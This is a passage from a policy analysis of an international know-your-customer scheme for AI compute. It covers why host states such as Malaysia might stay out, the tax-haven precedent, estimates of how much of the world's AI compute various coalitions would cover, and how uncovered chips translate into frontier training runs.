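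MIRI itself does not think every state has to join. In a November 2025 post, its governance team wrote that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" for a coalition that controls chip production and monitors large clusters. A non-member with few chips cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The team does consider membership vital for states that already have very large numbers of advanced chips. It expects most of them to join because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

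## Why a state that hosts data centres might stay out

Malaysia depends on both the United States and China, and its ministers spent November and early December 2026 working out how much of the new US rule on remote access they could accept. No KYC coalition exists yet, but the US rule already requires data centres in Malaysia to find out who owns their customers, so the ministers' reactions are good evidence of how a host state might respond to a wider scheme.

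### What a host has to lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the authorities approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion), which was 35.2 per cent of all the investment they approved in that period, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

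Some of the money promised in approved projects may never arrive. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Statistics of Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) in Malaysia* (2026) puts net foreign investment in the whole economy at RM65.9 billion for 2025, about half the value of the data-centre projects approved in nine months of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because approvals can include domestic money and several years of spending, while the net figure subtracts what investors take out. Chai's *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (2026) counts more than $34 billion from the large US and Chinese cloud companies.

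The country also keeps only part of what investors spend. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, the research office that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, finds gains in growth and employment but also limited domestic value added and pressure on natural resources. On economic grounds, a minister might therefore give up some projects without much regret, but few ministers can decide on those grounds alone when the projects make up a third of the investment they announce.

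Land and electricity are cheaper in Malaysia than in neighbouring Singapore, and Chinese companies are a large part of the demand for data centres there. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the investors, alongside Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba. The Malaysian bank Maybank called Chinese technology companies key drivers of data-centre growth across South-East Asia, in a research note reported by TechNode Global. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. In his view, up to half of the future capacity contracted in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the US rule. That estimate comes from one anonymous source and covers the whole region, not Malaysia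 alone.

How many of these tenants a host would lose by joining a coalition depends on what the checks are for. If the members only want to know who is training very large models, a Chinese tenant can identify itself and keep renting. If the checks serve US export controls, the provider needs a licence to keep supplying that tenant and may not get one. A host also has reason to suspect that a scheme set up only to identify customers would later be used for export controls, because a register of large customers would help officials enforce them.

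### What Malaysia's ministers say

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim describes Malaysia as friendly to everyone. *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 24 November that he had denied tilting towards China in an interview with the South China Morning Post, though he found Beijing generally easier to deal with. He said that if Washington forbids a US company to export to China, Malaysia will watch for breaches, because that is a matter between the US government and its company, but that this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese investors. He also said that foreign investors who want the government's help in protecting their supply chains would have to pay for it.

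He told parliament much the same on 1 December. Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). It would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, adding that he had told President Trump so at a recent meeting in Manila. He compared the US condition to a Saudi investor's request that Malaysian oil be sent to Saudi Arabia for processing.

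Anwar was talking about chip factories, not customer checks at data centres, but his reasoning carries over fairly easily. He treats US demands as terms that come with American investment, which Malaysia can respect without making them law for everyone. A KYC coalition would instead ask Malaysia for a law that binds every provider in the country, including a Chinese-owned one that rents out Chinese-made chips to Chinese customers. If Malaysia applied Anwar's reasoning to data centres, customer checks would cover only the sites that depend on US companies or US chips.

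The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has been more accommodating. He told operators to comply because the chips are strategic assets, and said the US rules would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to clarify how the rule affects services to third parties, and he expected US authorities to do more customer checks on transactions involving non-US customers. He complained that Malaysia had received no proof that tenants had re-exported chips, and said, "we cannot simply accuse." On 1 December he asked the United States for the names of companies that import Nvidia chips, because his officials lack proper records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

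A host may also have no domestic law to enforce. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari was asked on 12 November about a Malaysian company suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. The government is considering a law that would require developers to disclose a data centre's operator, location and number of chips. As Johari described it, these disclosures would identify who runs the chips but not necessarily who rents them.

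By 6 December Anwar had raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president because, he said, a common position among South-East Asian states "strengthens our arguments" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026). He put Malaysian exports to the United States at RM100 billion and said the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of semiconductor workers. These exports and jobs give him reason to bargain hard, but also to avoid a break with Washington.

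### Tracing owners, and trusting whoever keeps the records

Even a willing government may struggle to carry out the checks. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, explains why in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. Many Chinese technology companies hold their foreign businesses through several layers of companies in places such as the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, which disclose little about ownership. These layers change with every merger or reorganisation. Data-centre operators and regulators in South-East Asia often have no reliable, up-to-date record of the ultimate owner.

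A mechanical ownership test can miss control held through a simple chain of companies. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a Hong Kong company, which owns 40 per cent of the Malaysian tenant. Multiplying the two stakes gives the parent 24 per cent, just below the 25 per cent at which Egan and Heim's design would count an individual as an owner. Yet the parent controls the Hong Kong company, which may well control the tenant. To find out, somebody has to read the shareholder agreements and board appointments for each new customer.

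Mako thinks a lack of capacity, more than a lack of will, keeps many governments in the region from running know-your-customer checks. If so, a coalition could remove the obstacle by paying for investigators or sharing ownership records its members already hold. The burden of the checks is a weaker reason for staying out than the loss of Chinese tenants, which technical help would not offset.

Customers may also doubt that their information will stay private. Egan and Heim's checks produce a file with the home addresses and dates of birth of a customer's owners, and a record of how much compute the customer rents, from which a competitor could guess its plans. They do not require the provider to read what the customer stores or trains. If reports go to Washington, a Malaysian or Indian company has to trust US agencies with these records. Europeans have had similar doubts about US surveillance,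 and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because US intelligence agencies had too much access to it. A host could address this by keeping the files and passing on only the reports that meet an agreed test, but the other members would then have to trust the host.

### Reasons elsewhere

Other host states seem to have said less about customer checks specifically, so their likely reasons have to be inferred from their deals and long-standing policies.

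The Gulf states have been more willing to choose a side. Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that his company could not work with both the United States and China, and it began to phase out Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement that gave the US and Emirati governments security assurances. A government that can get chips and investment through its own deal may see little to gain from joining a general scheme, where it would accept similar duties and lose its special position.

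In Thailand, strict customer checks could embarrass the government that introduced them, because the state has an interest in companies the checks might affect. In January 2025, its Board of Investment approved a data-hosting project worth about $3.8 billion by TikTok, which a Chinese company founded. Mako notes that in May 2026 US authorities accused a Bangkok company with ties to the national AI programme of helping to divert Nvidia servers to China.

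Since 1948, Indonesia has described its foreign policy as "free and active", meaning that it aligns with no great power. In January 2025 it joined BRICS, whose members include China, Russia, India and Brazil. In Brazil, TikTok has chosen the north-eastern state of Ceará for a large data centre, and President Lula has proudly defended national control over digital policy in disputes with Washington. Under the US rule, exporting the most advanced chips to either country requires a licence, as it does for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

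India is not on that list. Since 1968 it has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. It could make the same objection to a scheme in which the United States and a few allies write rules for everyone who hosts their chips. Its February 2026 budget also proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres, so it is competing with Malaysia for that business.

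### The choice in numbers

A host's decision depends on what its neighbours do and on whether chips keep arriving. This table uses invented numbers for a host's yearly benefit from its data centres, in arbitrary units, with a baseline of 10 when nobody in the region requires checks.

| Host's choice | Neighbours stay out, chips keep coming | Neighbours join, chips keep coming | Neighbours join, chips go only to members |
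|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Join | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Running the checks costs a host 1 unit. A host that joins alone loses another 3 as tenants move to neighbouring states. If the neighbours have also joined, it loses only another 1, because tenants have fewer places to go. A host that stays out while the others join gains 2 from the customers who leave them. If that host stops receiving new chips, it has only the 3 that its existing chips earn.

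As long as chips keep coming, staying out is worth 4 more to the host than joining, whatever its neighbours do. But suppliers might cut off a host that stays out. If the chance of that is p and the neighbours have joined, staying out is worth 12 × (1 − p) + 3 × p, or 12 − 9p, and joining is worth 8. The two are equal when p is 4/9, so the host joins if it puts the risk of a cut-off above about 44 per cent.

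That threshold depends on the value of the chips already in place. If they would earn 7 a year instead of 3, the host would stay out until the risk reached 80 per cent. A government with a large stock of new chips can therefore risk ignoring a threat that would persuade one still waiting for its first delivery to join.

Anwar's search for a common position may have a second use, because a host's choice also depends on its neighbours. Joining alone is worthwhile for a host only if the risk of a cut-off is above 57 per cent (10 − 7p against 6). If the whole region could agree to join or stay out together, that threshold would fall to 29 per cent, because no host would lose tenants to the state next door. But a region that stays out together is harder to punish, since the chip makers would lose all of its orders at once, and the governments may expect the threat to be withdrawn.

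### What a trusted host gains

The table probably makes staying out look better for the host than it is. Lenders and investors act on their own view of the risk before any government cuts off chips. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with data-centre business, fell by as much as 19.35 per cent during trading on 17 November, after the US rule became known, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects which rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding.

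Investors may have feared the loss of Chinese tenants as much as any penalty for lax checks, so the fall in share prices is weaker evidence than it seems. Tan's remark is more relevant. A bank that lends for a data centre needs to know that the building will have chips and a tenant who can legally use them for years. A national system of checks makes that easier to establish for every project in the country.

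US investors also bring in more money than Chinese ones. Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of US investment across all industries, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Google alone has a US$15 billion project in the country. Mako warns that a state that allows diversion risks US sanctions, which could cut it off from US technology and scare away other investors. He adds that a state that follows Washington too eagerly may lose Chinese capital. He considers Singapore better placed than its neighbours because its strong export controls and mature industry already give it more room to manage competing demands.

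Suppose trusted status raises the value of joining in the table by 2, to 10, through cheaper loans and more US investment. Joining then becomes the better choice once the risk of a cut-off passes 22 per cent, down from 44. If lenders also take 2 off the value of staying out, the host does at least as well by joining even if it expects no cut-off. The decision would hardly affect some data centres, because they serve social media and online shops, so their owners have little reason to press the government either way.

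### How tax havens joined

The campaign against bank secrecy is the closest precedent for pressing reluctant hosts to report on their customers. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information with other states. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman used bank deposit data to show that after a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents held about 11 per cent less in the haven's banks. Most of the money seems to have moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, rather than gone home. The least cooperative havens therefore gained business, as the host that stays out does in the table's middle column.

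The United States then made refusal more expensive with a 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which set a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American clients. More than 100 governments reached agreements with the United States, including Switzerland, whose banks had built a business on secrecy. Under the most common form of agreement, a bank reports to its own government, which passes the information on. This let governments say that their banks were following domestic law. A compute scheme could use the same arrangement to address the objection to foreign rules and some of the doubts about privacy.

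Nearly every bank needs access to dollar payments every day, so the threat was easy to believe and its effect would have been immediate. Cutting off a data centre's supply of new chips would take longer to have an effect, because it can run for years on the chips it has. The United States has also never joined the wider standard that other governments adopted for exchanging bank information, and some of the money that left offshore banks afterwards appears to have moved to the United States. Malaysia's ministers could complain of a similar double standard on compute, because American providers have no general duty at home to identify the customers who train large models.

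## How much of the world's AI compute each coalition would cover

A coalition's coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that its members' laws can reach. Analysts know the world total fairly well, but the amount those laws can reach is harder to estimate, because a data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from another and run on chips from a third.

### Three ways to count a data centre in Johor

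Much of Malaysia's data-centre boom has happened in Johor, the state just across the water from Singapore. Suppose a US cloud company runs a data centre there with 100,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips.

The site is Malaysian if compute is counted by location. The case for counting this way is practical, since Malaysian officials can enter the building and Malaysian courts can fine the operator or order it to open its books. The site stays in the coverage gap until Malaysia joins the coalition, which would also bring in every other data centre in the country, including a Chinese-owned one next door.

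The same site is American if compute is counted by owner. The US government can order a US company to check its customers wherever its machines are, as the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have done. Such an order is weaker abroad. The company probably holds the site through a Malaysian subsidiary, Malaysian privacy law may limit what the subsidiary can send to a foreign government, and US inspectors need Malaysia's consent to visit. The US government's main means of enforcement is its power to punish the parent company.

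A count by owner can also assign compute to the wrong company. Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a Malaysian firm owned the Johor chips and leased all of them to Microsoft, the site would count as Malaysian, yet Microsoft would sign the contracts with the customers and could check who they were. The best count for KYC purposes would assign chips to the company that deals with the customer, but the available figures assign them to the owner.

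If sites are counted by technology, this one is American again, because Nvidia designed the chips. The US rule of November 2026 works on this basis. It applies to chips under US export control, whoever owns them, and depends on the customer's home country, so it covers the Johor building when a large customer is from Shanghai but not when one is from London. Taiwan could also make a claim on the site, since its chip manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

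Companies in the AI supply chain often do their work outside the country where they are headquartered. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries hold a position in it. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither being home to the companies nor hosting the work is enough on its own to give a government control.

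Location is the most cautious of the three measures for a KYC scheme, because it counts only sites that a member state can inspect. Ownership is less cautious and depends on how far companies obey their home government abroad. Technology instead measures how many providers the chip-supplying states could in principle set conditions for.

### The world total

Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100-equivalents, published in May 2026, counts chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI works mainly from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip makers report. It converts this revenue into numbers of chips, using prices and analysts' estimates of which models sold, and then into H100-equivalents.

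Confidence in the total varies by chip maker. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, add up to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that range, 1.4 million, is more than all the compute Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. Any coverage figure is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, even before considering where the chips are.

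Chips start working some time after they leave the factory. Chip makers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The server then has to reach a data centre, and technicians have to install and connect it. If the lag between delivery and operation is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

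World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026. Estimating from sales gives nearly the same total. The stock tripled during 2025, so that year's sales came to roughly 13 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring 2026 sales to about 33 million and the stock to 53 million. Both estimates extrapolate growth rates from the same research group, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic. About 50 million is a reasonable estimate for December 2026. With a one-quarter lag, perhaps 40 million of these would be in operation.

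Measuring compute in H100-equivalents favours some chips over others. After October 2023, Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the US export rules for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has a lot of fast memory and may be better than the H100 at running finished models. Counted one for one, those chips would have been more than 7 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, compared with about 1 per cent under the usual conversion. H100-equivalents are the better unit for a scheme that monitors large training runs. But they understate a holdout's capacity if the worry is a modest model that does a lot of reasoning when it answers, the problem Ord raised about training thresholds.

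### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18 per cent.

These figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Analysts can trace the chips through other countries' import records because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory and mounting both on a base. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports two more figures from the same research. The United States took 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies more on slower models. A Huawei Ascend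 910B, for example, counts as roughly a third of an H100.

An older method adds up the individual large clusters in each country, using news reports, company announcements and other records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) arrived at shares of about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a set of slides from the bank MUFG that credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve, adds less than 5 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent for everyone else. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, have marginal shares in Epoch AI's data on the same clusters.

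The two methods give similar shares for the United States but different shares for the rest of the world. Countries other than the United States and China hold 18 per cent in the customs-based estimate and around 10 per cent in the cluster data. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the cluster shares date from the spring of 2025. Visibility probably explains another part, because an American company tends to announce a giant site, while a mid-sized cluster in Malaysia or Norway may never make the news. The Chinese figure is uncertain in the cluster data too. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used that data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

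The customs-based shares are the better starting point for estimating coverage because they start from the chips themselves, so they should include small, unannounced sites. But customs records show only where goods arrived, and goods can be moved elsewhere afterward.

Counts of data centres are much less useful, because most data centres hold ordinary servers. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. A better measure is the number of countries that host data centres with the kind of compute advanced AI development needs. University of Oxford researchers counted only 32, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. A coalition therefore has fairly few possible members, but this count of countries doesn't distinguish one with a single suitable site from one with a hundred.

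### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Other owners, including xAI, accounted for the remaining 24 per cent or so. xAI's two Colossus data centres in Tennessee held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 3 per cent of the total.

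The 71 per cent owned by five American companies and the 72 per cent located in the United States are different sets of chips. The companies' share includes chips they run in Ireland, Malaysia and many other places, while the share located in the United States includes chips that belong to xAI, specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, universities and foreign firms. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore does not show how much compute US companies have abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats location as out of scope and notes only that building in other countries is fairly common for the largest US companies.

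The researchers assign chips to owners informally. They assign a data centre's chips to the technology company even if outside investors own part of the site or it is collateral for a loan. That suits a KYC count reasonably well, since the technology company usually runs the site. When a developer such as OpenAI rents chips from a cloud company, they count the cloud company as the owner, which also suits a scheme that places duties on providers.

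A law that applies only to rented compute would cover much less than the 71 per cent of the world's compute that these five companies own. Meta, which owns about 10 per cent, has no cloud business and so has no customers to check. Excluding Meta's share and the half of Google's that does not go to its cloud business leaves a little under half of the world's compute, and Amazon and Microsoft also use some of theirs for their own research. Coverage therefore depends more on whether the law extends to in-house use than on whether the Gulf states join. The coalition figures below assume that in-house use is covered, so they are upper limits for a scheme that covers only rentals.

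### Whose technology the chips use

American companies designed the chips that provide nearly all of the world's AI compute. Nvidia chips make up over 60 per cent of total compute in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and chips for Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent, which includes chips from Huawei, the main Chinese designer in the data, as well as Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally. At least 94 per cent of the compute in these estimates therefore runs on American designs. The true share is slightly lower, because the data omit smaller Chinese chip makers. Huawei is unlikely to change this share much soon, because Epoch AI expects its 2026 output to provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's.

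Counted by technology, the United States alone would have a gap of about 5 per cent, and adding members would hardly reduce it. But the 95 per cent it would cover includes Nvidia chips in China. Even where the January 2026 licences require customer checks, a Chinese company has to carry them out under a government that never asked for them. Most of the chips in China came with no such condition. A count by technology shows how many chips suppliers could have attached conditions to at sale, not how many are subject to customer checks in practice. The comparison of coalitions below therefore uses only location and ownership.

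### The coalitions compared

The customs-based figures show that the United States alone would leave 28 per cent of the world's AI compute uncovered, counted by location. Any coalition without China would leave at least about 10 per cent uncovered. The gap for other coalitions without China depends on how the remaining 18 per cent is divided among US allies, the Gulf, South-East Asia and other countries.

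Customs figures are least reliable for individual smaller host countries, because servers often pass through them on the way to somewhere else. The table therefore assumes that two-thirds of the 18 per cent, or 12 points, belongs to the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. It divides the other 6 points equally among the Gulf, South-East Asia and the rest of the world. The cluster data offer some support for the two-thirds share, since the EU alone accounts for nearly half of the compute they record outside the United States and China. The equal split of the remainder is a guess.

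| Coalition | Gap by location | Gap in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (stock of 20 million) | Gap in H100-equivalents, end of 2026 (extrapolated stock of 50 million) | Gap by owner, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 28% (customs-based estimate) | 5.6 million | 14 million | 5–26% (1 to 5.2 million) |
| United States, EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 16% (assumed; limits 10–28%) | 3.2 million | 8 million | 5–26%; no finer split |
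| Those states and the Gulf | 14% (assumed; limits 10–28%) | 2.8 million | 7 million | 5–26%; no finer split |
| Those states, the Gulf and South-East Asia | 12% (assumed; limits 10–28%) | 2.4 million | 6 million | 5–26%; no finer split |
| All of the above and China | 2% (assumed; limits 0–18%) | 0.4 million | 1 million | 0–21% (0 to 4.2 million) |

The allied group is the list that Heim and Egan proposed, except that Singapore is counted with South-East Asia. The gap is at its lower limit if all the compute outside the United States and China is in member states, and at its upper limit if none of it is. The EU hosts AI compute, so the true gap for the allied group must be well below 28 per cent.

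For ownership, the lower limit of 5 per cent is the share that Chinese companies own. The upper limit of 26 per cent adds every owner outside the five large US companies and xAI. Many of those other owners, such as CoreWeave, are American, so the upper limit is too high for any coalition that includes the United States. The ownership data group most of these other owners together, so the table cannot distinguish a coalition that includes the Gulf from one that does not.

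The assumed split has a modest effect on the result. Each percentage point of the world's compute equals 200,000 H100-equivalents in the 2025 stock and 500,000 in the 2026 stock. If South-East Asia holds 6 per cent of the world's compute and the allies 8, the allied gap rises from 16 to 20 per cent, or from 3.2 to 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is the same order of magnitude.

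A list of "the EU and allies" can accidentally leave out Norway. *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, a Ghana Report news article that relays Epoch AI's cluster data, ranks Norway fourth, behind the United States, China and the EU and ahead of Japan. Norway is outside the EU but normally adopts its single-market laws through the European Economic Area, so a customer-check law that the EU passed as single-market legislation would probably extend to Norway without separate negotiations.

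Washington could also require checks from both every provider on US soil and every US company abroad. The gap would then be only the chips outside the United States that US companies don't own. It would be at least 10 per cent, if US companies owned everything outside the United States and China, and at most 26. If US companies own half of the 18 per cent, the gap would be 19 per cent, only 3 points more than the assumed gap for the whole allied group. A US law that reached US companies abroad might therefore add nearly as much coverage as persuading the EU and five other governments to pass their own laws, although the allies could enforce the checks in person and Washington could not.

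Adding China to the allied group would cut the gap by about 10 points, more than any other addition. The Gulf and South-East Asia would each cut it by 2 points on the assumed split. China would also differ most from the other additions, because most of the compute there belongs to Chinese companies, and a Chinese law would have to bind them.

The share of AI compute that a coalition leaves uncovered can fall while the uncovered amount grows. If the United States keeps taking 78 per cent of new chips, its share of the total rises towards 78 per cent and the gap for a US-only scheme falls towards 22 per cent. But 22 per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents is 11 million, about twice the 5.6 million (28 per cent of 20 million) uncovered a year earlier. Reporting only the share would hide this increase.

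### What the figures leave out

The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. Together with the roughly one million that Chinese companies acquired legally, this makes about 1.7 million, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the stock. That is close to the customs-based estimate of 10 per cent, so the 5 per cent lower limit in the ownership column is almost certainly too low. The Chinese share also excludes any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is counted under the host country in location data and under the provider in ownership data.

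Re-exports distort estimates of how much compute intermediate countries host. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst relying on the Malaysian records would count about $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when they had gone on to China. At about $25,000 per H100, and ignoring the cost of other server components, that is at most about 130,000 H100s, which is less than 1 per cent of the world stock but could be a large part of what Malaysia appears to host. The Chinese records revealed this discrepancy, but customs records would not reveal one if the exporter and the importer both misdescribed the goods.

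Some chips have been sold but are not in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would equal 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. An analyst could count them as China's, as another jurisdiction's or not yet at all, depending on how they treat Hong Kong and unsold or uninstalled chips. Each choice changes China's share by a percentage point or more.

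The figures cover only chips already delivered, so they exclude planned sites. The Federal Reserve plots planned clusters up to 2030 but leaves out China for lack of information.

Total compute is also a poor guide to where a frontier training run could take place, since such a run normally needs one very large site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China as a whole has about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States, so on this one comparison it lags further behind in its largest sites than in its total. One pair of data centres is thin evidence for this pattern, but if it holds elsewhere, a coalition that includes the United States would cover a larger share of the sites that matter for frontier training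 than of compute in general.

The problem is worse for smaller hosts. On the assumed split, South-East Asia had 2 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, or 400,000 H100-equivalents. The table does not show whether this compute is at one site larger than Colossus 1 or spread across 80 sites of 5,000 chips each. Site-level data would help, but the public map of large data centres that accompanies the ownership data still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

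### Data that would settle the figure

The most valuable missing number is how much compute US companies run in each foreign country, which the companies already know. The six-monthly figures that Heim and Egan wanted from cloud companies would come close to it if the Commerce Department also asked where the chips are. An analyst could then narrow the range of 10 to 26 per cent for a US law with foreign reach to a single estimate, and see how much of the Gulf's and South-East Asia's capacity such a law would already cover.

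Host governments hold the rest of the data needed for these counts. If every host country kept a register based on the disclosures Malaysia is considering, analysts could count compute by location and by owner from the same list, and tell one large site from 80 small ones. The register would also have to record chip type, because a hundred thousand of Nvidia's newest chips amount to many times more H100-equivalents than a hundred thousand H20s. A government could falsify its own register to hide capacity, so for treaty purposes other states would need to check the entries against chip makers' sales records. This is feasible for most of the stock, because analysts can already trace most chips to their owners.

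If chips reported their own location, it could be possible to detect the ones that leave the register. US policymakers are interested in location verification mainly as a way to detect smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of three Georgetown University researchers who studied the methods. It would also help detect re-exports and stockpiles like the one in Hong Kong. But knowing where a chip is does not identify who rents it, and the main public attempt to estimate chip use, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers only five leading developers.

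Only 32 countries host the relevant data centres, and most of the uncertainty in the coalition table comes from the few in the Gulf and South-East Asia and from the foreign sites of five American companies. Reliable reports from those governments and companies would narrow the range for the allied coalition from 18 points to a few, without a full census of the world's AI chips.

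## How much uncovered compute is enough for a frontier training run

If the Gulf, South-East Asia and China all joined the United States and its allies, roughly a million H100-equivalents might still be uncovered at the end of 2026. A short formula converts a number of chips into the size of the training run they could complete. The number of chips it gives for a frontier run is a minimum, because developing a model takes a great deal of compute besides the final run.

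### From chips to operations

The formula multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is less certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training, while Heim and Egan used 40. One H100 completes about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent, and about 1.2 × 10^21 at 15 per cent.

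The table applies the formula to three amounts of compute: 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the 12 million TPP threshold above which the US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for Chinese customers, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. The rental costs use Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Uncovered compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days at 35% of peak | FLOP in 90 days at 15% of peak | Cost of renting the chips |
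|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the end-2025 stock | 200,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | $650 million to $1.3 billion |
| 12 million TPP | 760 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^23 | $2.5 million to $4.9 million |
| A 100 MW site | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $290 million to $580 million |

The chip count for the 100-megawatt site is based on OpenAI's data centres, which drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses other chips and gets less compute from the same power. It has about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, or about 64,000 per 100 megawatts.

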